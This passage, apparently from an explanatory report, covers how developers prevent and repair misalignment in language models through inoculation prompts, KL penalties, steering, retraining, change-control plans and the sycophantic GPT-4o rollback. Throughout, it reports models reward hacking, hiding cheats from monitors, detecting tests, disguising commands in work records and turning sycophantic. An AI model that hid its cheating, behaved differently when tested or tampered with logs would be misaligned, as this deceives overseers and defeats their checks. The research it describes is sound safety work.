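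Some of the damage came before reinforcement learning. Training on the documents alone raised the score on the blackmail test from almost 0 to about 0.9, and the researchers could not fully explain why. The documents also made the later training more harmful. With the blackmail test excluded, learning to cheat raised the score by 0.134 in the model trained on the documents and by only 0.033 in the ordinary model.

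The second of those figures also affects how much we can learn about inoculation from the experiment. If cheating did little damage on most of the tests, inoculation had little to prevent, so the evidence that it works is weaker than the evidence that the documents backfired.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because the model already associated reward hacking with bad character, and 200 million tokens could not undo what it had learned from far more pretraining text. To test this, they wrote other documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the ethical view that only results matter. The original model had no such association. After training on these documents and learning to cheat, the model gave more consequentialist answers. This supports their explanation, but the two sets of documents differed in other ways. The experiment also covered only one model, and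 a developer with far more text, or with documents about the specific tricks, might do better.

Almost any interview with the model would have suggested that the documents had worked, which is worrying for a developer. The fictional shipping clerk was misleading in the same way, because it could still recite its Charter after it had stopped following it.

### A replication that found no benefit

Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking made its models broadly misaligned and that inoculation prevented this. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the results with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat reliably, but only some became noticeably more misaligned.

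To test inoculation, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model six times, each with a different ending to the prompt. Some endings forbade cheating and others invited it. The model learned to cheat every time, and fastest when the prompt asked it to. On the blackmail and framing tests, runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misconduct, the opposite of what Anthropic had found.

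This is weak evidence against the method, because there was only one run for each ending and rates of misconduct were low on most tests. In the comments on Golechha and colleagues' post, a reader and a respondent agreed that the wide margins of error made it hard to draw conclusions. The runs also included a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the researchers later suspected that this penalty reduced misalignment by itself.

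### Keeping the model close to where it started

That penalty is a common part of reinforcement learning. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before the training, called the reference model, and subtract points when the new model's answers become too different from the copy's. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P*(*z*) is the probability that the new model gives answer *z*, and *Q*(*z*) is the probability that the reference model gives it, the divergence is

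D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*z*) × ln(*P*(*z*) / *Q*(*z*))

where Σ means adding up the results for all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. Training then aims for the highest value of

average reward − β × D(*P* ‖ *Q*)

in which β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, as the textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually estimate the divergence one token at a time as the model writes.

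Consider a model that faces questions it can't answer. At first it guesses 20% of the time and otherwise admits that it doesn't know. A guess earns 0.5 points on average, and an admission earns nothing. Without a penalty, training would push the model to guess every time. With one, the best share of guesses, *q*, satisfies

*q* / (1 − *q*) = (0.2 / 0.8) × e^(0.5/β)

If β is 0.1, the model will end up guessing 97% of the time, so the penalty hardly helps. If β is 1, it will guess only 29% of the time.

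But the formula would be the same if the behaviour that began at 20% were a better way of solving equations, because it measures how much behaviour has changed and not whether the change is good. A penalty strong enough to prevent the bluffing would therefore also prevent the model from learning the better method. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically. With an imperfect reference model, an ordinary penalty loses some correct answers even when training works as well as it can.

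The penalty may also only delay cheating. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, cheating rose sharply at step 83 instead of step 72, and the model then cheated about as much as it did without the penalty.

Golechha and colleagues noticed another possible drawback of the penalty. With it, their models more often wrote out an honest attempt at a problem and then submitted a cheat anyway, which would have made the cheating harder to spot from the reasoning. They saw this in only a few runs and do not claim to have established the cause.

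### Mixing in good examples and steering

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared the KL penalty with four other measures. These included inoculation with the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant" and a penalty on changes in the model's internal activity instead of its answers.

**Mixing in data** means adding ordinary, well-behaved examples to the training set, so that a model that turned into a bad character would do worse on part of its training. Kaczér and colleagues improved on random selection by choosing the examples that would best counter misalignment. They scored each example by how much less likely its answer was under several deliberately misaligned models than under a normal one. They kept the highest-scoring examples but excluded refusals, which had made the model's answers less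 coherent. The chosen examples added 5% to the training data.

**Preventive steering** changes the model's internal activity during training. Researchers recorded the average activity while the model answered questions under an "evil" prompt and under a helpful one. The difference between the two averages, called a persona vector, is a direction that corresponds to evil. They added this vector to the model's activity throughout training and removed it afterward. Because the vector already supplied the bad character, training built less of it into the weights.

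The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on subtly harmful examples about code, law, medicine and security, then asked it questions on other subjects. The first two columns of results in the table are averages over those four training sets. The next column shows how well the model learned arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The last column shows a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics after reinforcement learning, compared with 66.3% before it.

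| Measure | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Swapped arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Penalty on internal changes | 18.8% | 17.8% | 34.0% | not tested |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| Mixing in selected data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 35.7% | 91.3% (random data) |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 35.6% | 91.0% |

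The KL penalty prevented nearly all the misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, which required answers very unlike its old ones. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. In reinforcement learning, how much the penalty hurt performance depended on its strength, β. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered the mathematics score from 87.7% to 61.3%, which is worse than with no training.

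Preventive steering worked best when the model learned from written examples, but it failed in reinforcement learning. Even with much weaker steering, the mathematics score stayed at 66.0%, so the model had learned nothing. One likely reason is that a model in reinforcement learning has to produce its own attempts, and if steering makes those attempts bad, the model has few successes to learn from.

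Mixing in selected data came closest to preventing misalignment without reducing capability, though it resulted in more incoherent answers than steering or the KL penalty did. The same 5% of extra data reduced misaligned answers by 95% in the smaller model, but by only 85% in a model with 32 billion weights.

Inoculation showed the opposite pattern, with a 39% reduction in the smaller model and an 85% reduction in the larger one. Golechha and colleagues had tested it on a model with 7 billion weights, and Jose and Stastny on one with 70 billion, so size may partly explain why their results disagreed. A larger model may be better at treating the instruction as a reason for the bad behaviour. But the studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so this is only a guess.

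Kaczér and colleagues ran most of their tests only once. More importantly, all their evidence on misalignment comes from training on written examples. Their reinforcement learning experiment measured whether the model could still learn mathematics, not whether the measures protected its values. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists as an important next question whether good conduct survives later reinforcement learning for capability, and whether mixing in other data makes a difference.

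### Removing a persona during training

Nadaf tried a more drastic intervention on a model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf made a bad character unavailable to the model while it trained, instead of adding the character during training and removing it afterwards.

To find the character, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Because only the description changed, it had to be the source of any difference in the model's internal activity. Across code, medicine, finance and sport, the differences lay in largely the same few directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace. Nadaf then removed the part of the model's activity in those directions while training it on bad advice.

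This measure reduced the share of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%, so the choice of directions mattered. In a separate test, adding activity in the chosen directions to the original model, with no harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

However, the measure also eliminated the behaviour that the training was supposed to teach, and the model's score for reproducing it fell from 0.902 to zero. In this case the behaviour was reckless advice, so losing it did no harm. A model trained on harmless material kept what it had learned, but Nadaf does not treat that result as independent evidence, because the scoring relied on the same judgement of whether an answer was aligned. Nadaf also did not run general capability tests, so the effect on useful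 skills such as programming is unknown.

Nadaf also tried to repair misaligned models by editing their weights after training, in three ways:

- The first edit tried to remove the bad disposition but keep the model's ability to portray a bad character. It reduced the ability more than the disposition.
- The second subtracted the part of the weight change that lay in the persona directions. This part made up only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not help.
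- The third tried to stop the weights from producing activity in those directions. A small artificial push in the same directions brought the misalignment back as easily as in an unedited model.

All three edits used the same method to turn the persona directions into weight changes, so another method might succeed. Removing the directions from a finished model's activity while it answered questions worked somewhat better, but reduced misalignment by only about a third.

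Steering a model during training can increase misalignment if it pushes in the wrong direction. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a model with 7 billion weights away from a bad persona as it trained, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is the reverse of the one for preventive steering: when something pushes a model away from a character during training, the weights can compensate by moving towards it.

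## How much cheaper does retraining make late repair?

Retraining can make a late repair far cheaper for a language model than for a drug or an aircraft. In one experiment, 35 short training steps removed nearly all of a model's measured misbehaviour, and in 2025 OpenAI replaced a faulty version of ChatGPT's model for all users in about a day. But replacing a model doesn't help anyone it has already harmed, and it works only if someone notices the fault and the developer still controls the copies. A repair that requires repeating pretraining can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take many months.

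### Why a model is easier to repair

After the deaths at Devonport Hospital, investigators had to find each suspect bottle individually, and they traced only 155 of the 666. A developer that runs a model on its own servers knows where every copy is and can replace them all. Users don't have to install anything, as they do with most software patches.

The developer can also restore a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. From then on, everyone who uses the hosted model gets the old version. The maker of valsartan could have returned to its old process, but that would not have removed the impurity from tablets already in people's homes.

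Short training may even remove a fault without losing what the model has learned since. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, which used 140 examples, or about 2% as many as the insecure code training, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, because of a single ambiguous answer. Training the misaligned model on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

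Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies only to this type of misalignment. Developers may therefore still have reason to spend money on preventing other faults, even those they can reliably detect. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that unrelated good examples may mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, without fully reversing the original lesson.

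Cheating learned through reinforcement learning was harder to remove, since the late repairs by Lu and colleagues did not carry over to new tasks. A light repair may also be easy to undo. The fictional shipping clerk mostly abandoned its Charter after 164 contrary examples, about as many as Wang and colleagues needed to repair GPT-4o. Continuing to train a repaired model for capability could undo the repair. As a preventive measure, Wang and colleagues recommend checking training data especially carefully near the end of training.

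### What each repair costs

Going back to an earlier release takes almost no computing, and the developer already knows something about how that version behaves in use. But the model loses everything it learned later, including useful skills.

Training the faulty model further keeps most of those skills. A few hundred examples cost little to train on, so testing the repaired model may well cost more than the repair. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that before updating ChatGPT's model, the company runs automated tests and safety evaluations, has experts talk to the new model at length, and tries it on a small number of users. A developer has good reason to repeat these checks after a repair, because new training can disturb behaviour unrelated to the fault.

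If the fault came from reinforcement learning, the developer may have to correct the tasks or rewards and repeat the run. Public estimates rarely separate the cost of reinforcement learning from the rest of training. Denain and Wu (2026) count pretraining and post-training together in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They assume that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so the same number of calculations costs more.

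Testing checkpoints during training is a form of in-process control that catches faults sooner and makes repairs cheaper, because the developer may have to repeat only part of the run. If a run lasts 100 days and the developer tests a checkpoint every ten days, fixing a fault that shows up in the next test means repeating about ten days of training. Fixing a fault that shows up only at the end could mean repeating all 100.

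Repeating pretraining is the most expensive option. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs for the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research, much of which the company would not have to repeat. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 23% (about $32 million) and 12% (about $27 million) of such spending, though both estimates are rough. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive single run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

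The largest companies could afford that. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's estimates, cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in one year on training its models. The delay may be a bigger problem than the cost. Epoch AI also found that training runs for leading models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and expects them to reach nine months by around 2027, so a company that repeated one would lose most of a year to its competitors.

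That gives developers a strong reason to look for a cheaper repair even when the fault comes from pretraining. They could, for example, add documents about well-behaved AI late in training, as in *Alignment Pretraining*.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Moisture and force combined similarly in the tablet example.

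The checks before release gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model was "slightly" off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users in the trial were also more likely to come back each day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

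The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and the model replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted roughly five days.

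That is much faster than the 20 months between the second 737 MAX crash and the aircraft's return to service. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so a great many people could have used the faulty version in five days. It is hard to tell how much harm they suffered. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. But those cases cover ChatGPT in general, not only the April update.

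The restored version also had a milder form of the fault. It dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. OpenAI didn't introduce a less validating default model until August, with GPT-5. Users therefore had the obvious fault for five days and the milder one for more than four months.

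Average ratings from a trial can miss harm to a small group. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and their experiences would hardly affect the average. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by then, and 0.07% of them is 560,000 people. The estimate counts users who may be vulnerable, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

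A company that can replace every copy of a model may still face pressure not to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users had become attached to GPT-4o's personality and objected when GPT-5 replaced it. Altman responded by bringing GPT-4o back for paying users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end.

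### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update quickly only because it ran the model itself. A developer that publishes a model's weights can release a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. In the Marketing AI Institute's account of the episode, a commentator named Roetzer points out that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model this way.

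Some people will never hear about the correction, and others may prefer the old version. Any companies that have trained the faulty weights further for their own products would have to repeat that work on the corrected model. In this respect, publishing weights is more like shipping saline than running a website, although weights have no expiry date to take old copies out of use.

### Approving changes in advance

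Makers of medical devices that use AI also want to retrain their products after release. In the US, a manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

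The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) asks manufacturers to describe each planned change, explain how they will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. These may include retraining on more data to improve accuracy, accepting images from additional cameras, or adapting the device to a particular group of patients, but they must not alter the device's intended use.

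One of the FDA's invented examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. In one scenario, the retrained software also turns out to predict emergencies. The manufacturer would have to apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

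For each change, the manufacturer needs evidence of several kinds:

- It must keep the test data separate from the data used for training.
- It must set the passing score in advance and test the whole device, including functions that the change was not supposed to affect.
- It should compare the new version with both the original and the most recent one. Otherwise, ten updates could each lose one percentage point of accuracy and pass, although together they had lost ten.
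- It should explain how it will inform users and monitor the device after the update. The FDA also suggests considering when to return to an earlier version.

If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again only if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. No such rule stops language model developers from retraining and retesting until a model passes.

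An update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors recognise a scarring disease of the lungs from chest scans, shows how this works. The software's developers, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, report in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) that they tested the second version on the same 300 patients as the first. Their plan required them to show that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse. It identified 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, and the old one identified 34, a difference that could easily be chance. The new version also uses a breathing measurement, and when that is missing, the software uses the old version. Testing on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but a company that did so for many updates could end up tuning its software to those patients.

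These plans give a company much the same freedom that a design space gives a drug maker. But the maker of an AI device usually can't predict exactly what retraining will do, so the FDA approves a way of testing each new version instead. The plan is a form of design-time assurance, but it depends heavily on end-of-line inspection.

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, at 28 of 168. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider defined it in advance, but the law does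 not specify how detailed the definition must be.

A general-purpose chatbot would be hard to fit into such a plan, since it has no narrow intended use. A plan might not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which would probably have passed if the plan had relied on the tests OpenAI was using. OpenAI would have needed to anticipate sycophancy and set a limit on it, just as the maker of valsartan would have needed to anticipate NDMA. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement.

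### When prevention is still worth paying for

The decision rule for prevention counts both repairs and escaped defects. For a model, it helps to split the cost of an escaped defect into the cost of the repair, *c*ᵣ, and the harm done beforehand. If the defect does *h* units of harm a day for *t* days, prevention pays for itself when

*c*ₚ < *r* × *p* × [*c*ᵣ + (1 − *d*) × *h* × *t*]

As before, the measure costs *c*ₚ and prevents a share *r* of defects that occur with probability *p*, and *d* is the chance of removing a defect before release. Retraining lowers *c*ᵣ, and quickly replacing hosted copies lowers *t*.

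The table uses invented numbers. The defect has a 20% chance of occurring, the measure prevents half of such defects, the developer removes 90% of the rest before release, and an escaped defect does 100 units of harm a day.

| Defect | Cost of repair | Days in use if it escapes | Most that prevention is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, users notice at once | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Hosted model, hard to notice | 1 | 120 | 120.1 |
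| Hosted model, users notice at once, but the repair requires new pretraining | 1,000 | 5 | 105 |
| Published weights, old copies stay in use | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000.1 |

In the first row, making retraining free would lower the value of prevention only from 5.1 to 5, because nearly all the expected loss comes from harm in the five days before the developer withdraws the model. In the third row, the developer can go back to an older model while it repeats pretraining, so the harm stays the same, but the repair makes prevention about 20 times more valuable. The last row covers the case where everyone keeps using the old weights. If nine in ten people switched at once, prevention would still be worth about 100 units.

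The second row is closest to the milder sycophancy in the March version of GPT-4o. Even if that version did only a tenth as much harm each day as the April update, it would have done more than twice as much in total because it was in use for longer. For a defect like this, better detection can replace much of the prevention. Raising *d* from 90% to 99% would reduce the value of prevention from 120 units to 12, if retraining removes the defects the developer finds rather than just hiding them.

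## Can a retrained model pass its tests and still be faulty?

A retrained model can pass its tests and still be faulty, because retraining can remove a fault from the situations a test covers and leave it in others. In one experiment, models trained on a mix of good and bad examples answered ordinary questions well, but 22% to 31% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a format like that of the bad examples. Training can also teach a model to hide a fault, because it reinforces any behaviour that passes. Nobody knows how often this happens in commercial models, but even a small share of failed repairs makes prevention much more valuable.

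### Faults that need a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data or its setting. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Training on insecure code alone normally makes a model misaligned on unrelated subjects. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times. They asked the questions both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer inside a snippet of Python code.

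| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment in the code-like format. The bad answers had little to do with code and included harmful advice, extreme views and lies, as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

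A topic can also cue misaligned answers. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poison, and all the poisoned ones were for fish or seafood. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The same model matched the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

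Asking more plain questions would not have exposed these faults. If one real conversation in ten resembled the code-like format, the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code would misbehave in about 2% of all conversations. By the sampling formula, a random sample of about 130 conversations would then have a 95% chance of including a bad one. But a million plain questions would still give an estimate below 0.4%, because they are not a random sample of what users ask.

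### Repairing the model afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code alone and then tried to repair them with good conversations. After 10,000 of these, only 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers in the code-like format were misaligned. That was still about ten times the rate for plain questions, and the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

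Repair therefore did far better than dilution, even though the repaired model had started with nothing but insecure code. The order of training may explain this. A model trained on good and bad examples together can fit both by behaving differently in different settings, but a final stage of only good examples no longer reinforces the bad behaviour. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the amounts of data also differed. Still, the result supports the earlier finding that brief training on good examples can remove most of this kind of misalignment.

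A repair seems to work best in the situations its training data covers. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment caused by reward hacking in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models carried out tasks with software tools.

### When the protective instruction becomes the cue

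Inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that a bad behaviour is acceptable, can create new cues that trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models gave few misaligned answers without an instruction, but many more under some harmless instructions, such as one to be direct and honest. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code reacted this way.

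In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of them, this almost eliminated the Hitler answers as long as the prompt contained no instruction. When the training instruction was put back in the prompt, the rate was nearly 100%. Telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters also produced Hitler answers in many cases, so a developer could not have found all the cues by looking for prompts similar in meaning to the training instruction.

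Training a model on its own answers weakened the cues, and so did including written reasoning in the training data. When GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly from another model's answers, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time under the training instruction. The rate was 11.6% when it learned from its own answers. Including written reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's reinforcement learning has both features, which may help explain why the company found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%.

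These experiments prove that a model can look sound in standard tests and misbehave in others. They can't show how often this happens in commercial models, because the researchers chose the bad data themselves, used small training sets and did no reinforcement learning. A real developer's data probably contains a much smaller share of bad examples, but the developer may not know what they are, and so may not know which cues to try. Dubiński and colleagues still think the measures can be worth using, because they reduce misalignment overall.

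### Passing has more than one cause

When a mechanic replaces a leaking fuel pipe, the inspection afterwards doesn't affect the new pipe, but in reinforcement learning the score determines how training changes the model. A model can score well by doing the task honestly or by cheating in a way the grader misses.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple model from evolutionary theory to work out which behaviour will prevail. The numbers here are illustrative. Completing a task earns 1 point, and the effort of honest work subtracts 0.2. Cheating subtracts 0.02, and hiding it subtracts another 0.05. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. The table gives the average score for each behaviour, and training favours the available behaviour with the highest score.

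| Behaviour | No correction | Reward cancelled if caught | No reward for any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.98 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.93 | 0.63 | −0.07 |

Without the penalty, open cheating is the model's best choice on every task. With the penalty, the model works honestly on tasks it knows it can solve, but on impossible tasks it switches from open cheating to hidden cheating. The monitor's alerts on impossible tasks fall by two-thirds, even though the model still cheats every time. Giving up on those tasks would become the best choice only if the monitor caught more than 93% of hidden cheating.

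A model often can't determine whether a task is possible. With these numbers, hidden cheating is the better strategy whenever the model's estimate of the chance that a task is impossible exceeds about 21%. Tasks that may be impossible are common. In the July 2026 test during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

If developers repair the task so that no cheat earns a reward, the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' experiment, in which task repair worked. Developers can also reward a model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Here that reward would have to exceed 0.63, and developers would have to check some of the reports, or the model could claim that hard tasks were impossible. Hochberg says that OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward such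 reports. The company also leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an attempt, to avoid training models to evade the monitors.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, concludes that training can teach a model to treat a safety rule as an obstacle if breaking the rule earns more reward on average than obeying it, even after penalties. Baum adds that separate alignment training may not fix this, because a model that can distinguish it from task training may learn to follow the rules only during alignment training.

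Both arguments are theoretical. Hochberg acknowledges that nobody has tested his conditions on language model training, and the costs and detection rates would be hard to measure.

### Google's accidental experiment

In October 2026, Google described a similar case, a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

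Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), found that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of how often the model cheated, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, but a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run, separate from any model Google released, and it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

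### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers might deal with faults that depend on a cue by training the model to behave the same way with and without it. This is a form of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts. Nobody has to write correct answers for this training, because the model's own answers serve as the targets.

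In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on open models that they had deliberately given one of four faults. Reward hacking became less common in 63% of the main runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy became less common in only 25%, and usually got worse. The fourth fault, reliance on misleading patterns in the data, showed no clear trend.

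The method with the largest effects trained the model so that its internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue matched its activity on the same prompt without the cue. On average, it reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17, but increased sycophancy by 19. The sycophantic models often agreed with wrong answers even without the cue, so the training copied the fault into more situations. Africa and Mani also found that sycophantic answers were much alike, while reward hacks varied widely. Rewarding consistency may therefore strengthen a fault that takes a consistent form, even if it weakens one that varies.

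Consistency training had much less effect on models already trained as assistants. In Llama models, it raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the versions without assistant training but had almost no average effect in the versions with it. The researchers created the faults artificially, so naturally occurring ones may respond differently.

A model with conditional misalignment behaves well without the cue that triggers its misbehavior, so consistency training might help it. But a developer would have to know the cue and check for other faults afterwards. On a test of harmful requests, the average compliance score, where higher is worse, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs.

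### Products that recognise their inspection

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software, known as a defeat device, that detected official emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

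Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the high emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In December 2014, before admitting to the defeat device, Volkswagen recalled about half a million cars in the US for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found the update had helped only a little. More of the usual laboratory tests would have made the repair look successful.

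Volkswagen's cars detected tests and behaved well during them. Conditional misalignment can occur even in a model with no information about testing. GPT-4o misbehaved when it encountered a cue that the standard tests happened to lack. In both cases, the test conditions differ from normal use in a way that changes the product's behaviour.

Language models can also recognise tests, and Hochberg cites research showing that they often do. Before breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's models read the test's code and the paper describing it to work out how they would be scored. They wrongly believed the scorer would check the records of their work, and disguised some commands in about 7% of the records investigators examined. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs used by its graders or monitors. The models discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, so the incident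 does not show that training had taught them to conceal it. Google now assesses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, according to the contents of Google's report.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests, but a model could acquire similar behaviour without anyone intending it, if good conduct earns rewards only in situations that look like tests. Hochberg describes a precedent in simple computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researcher Ofria removed any programs that copied themselves faster than their parents during a test. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying themselves until it was over.

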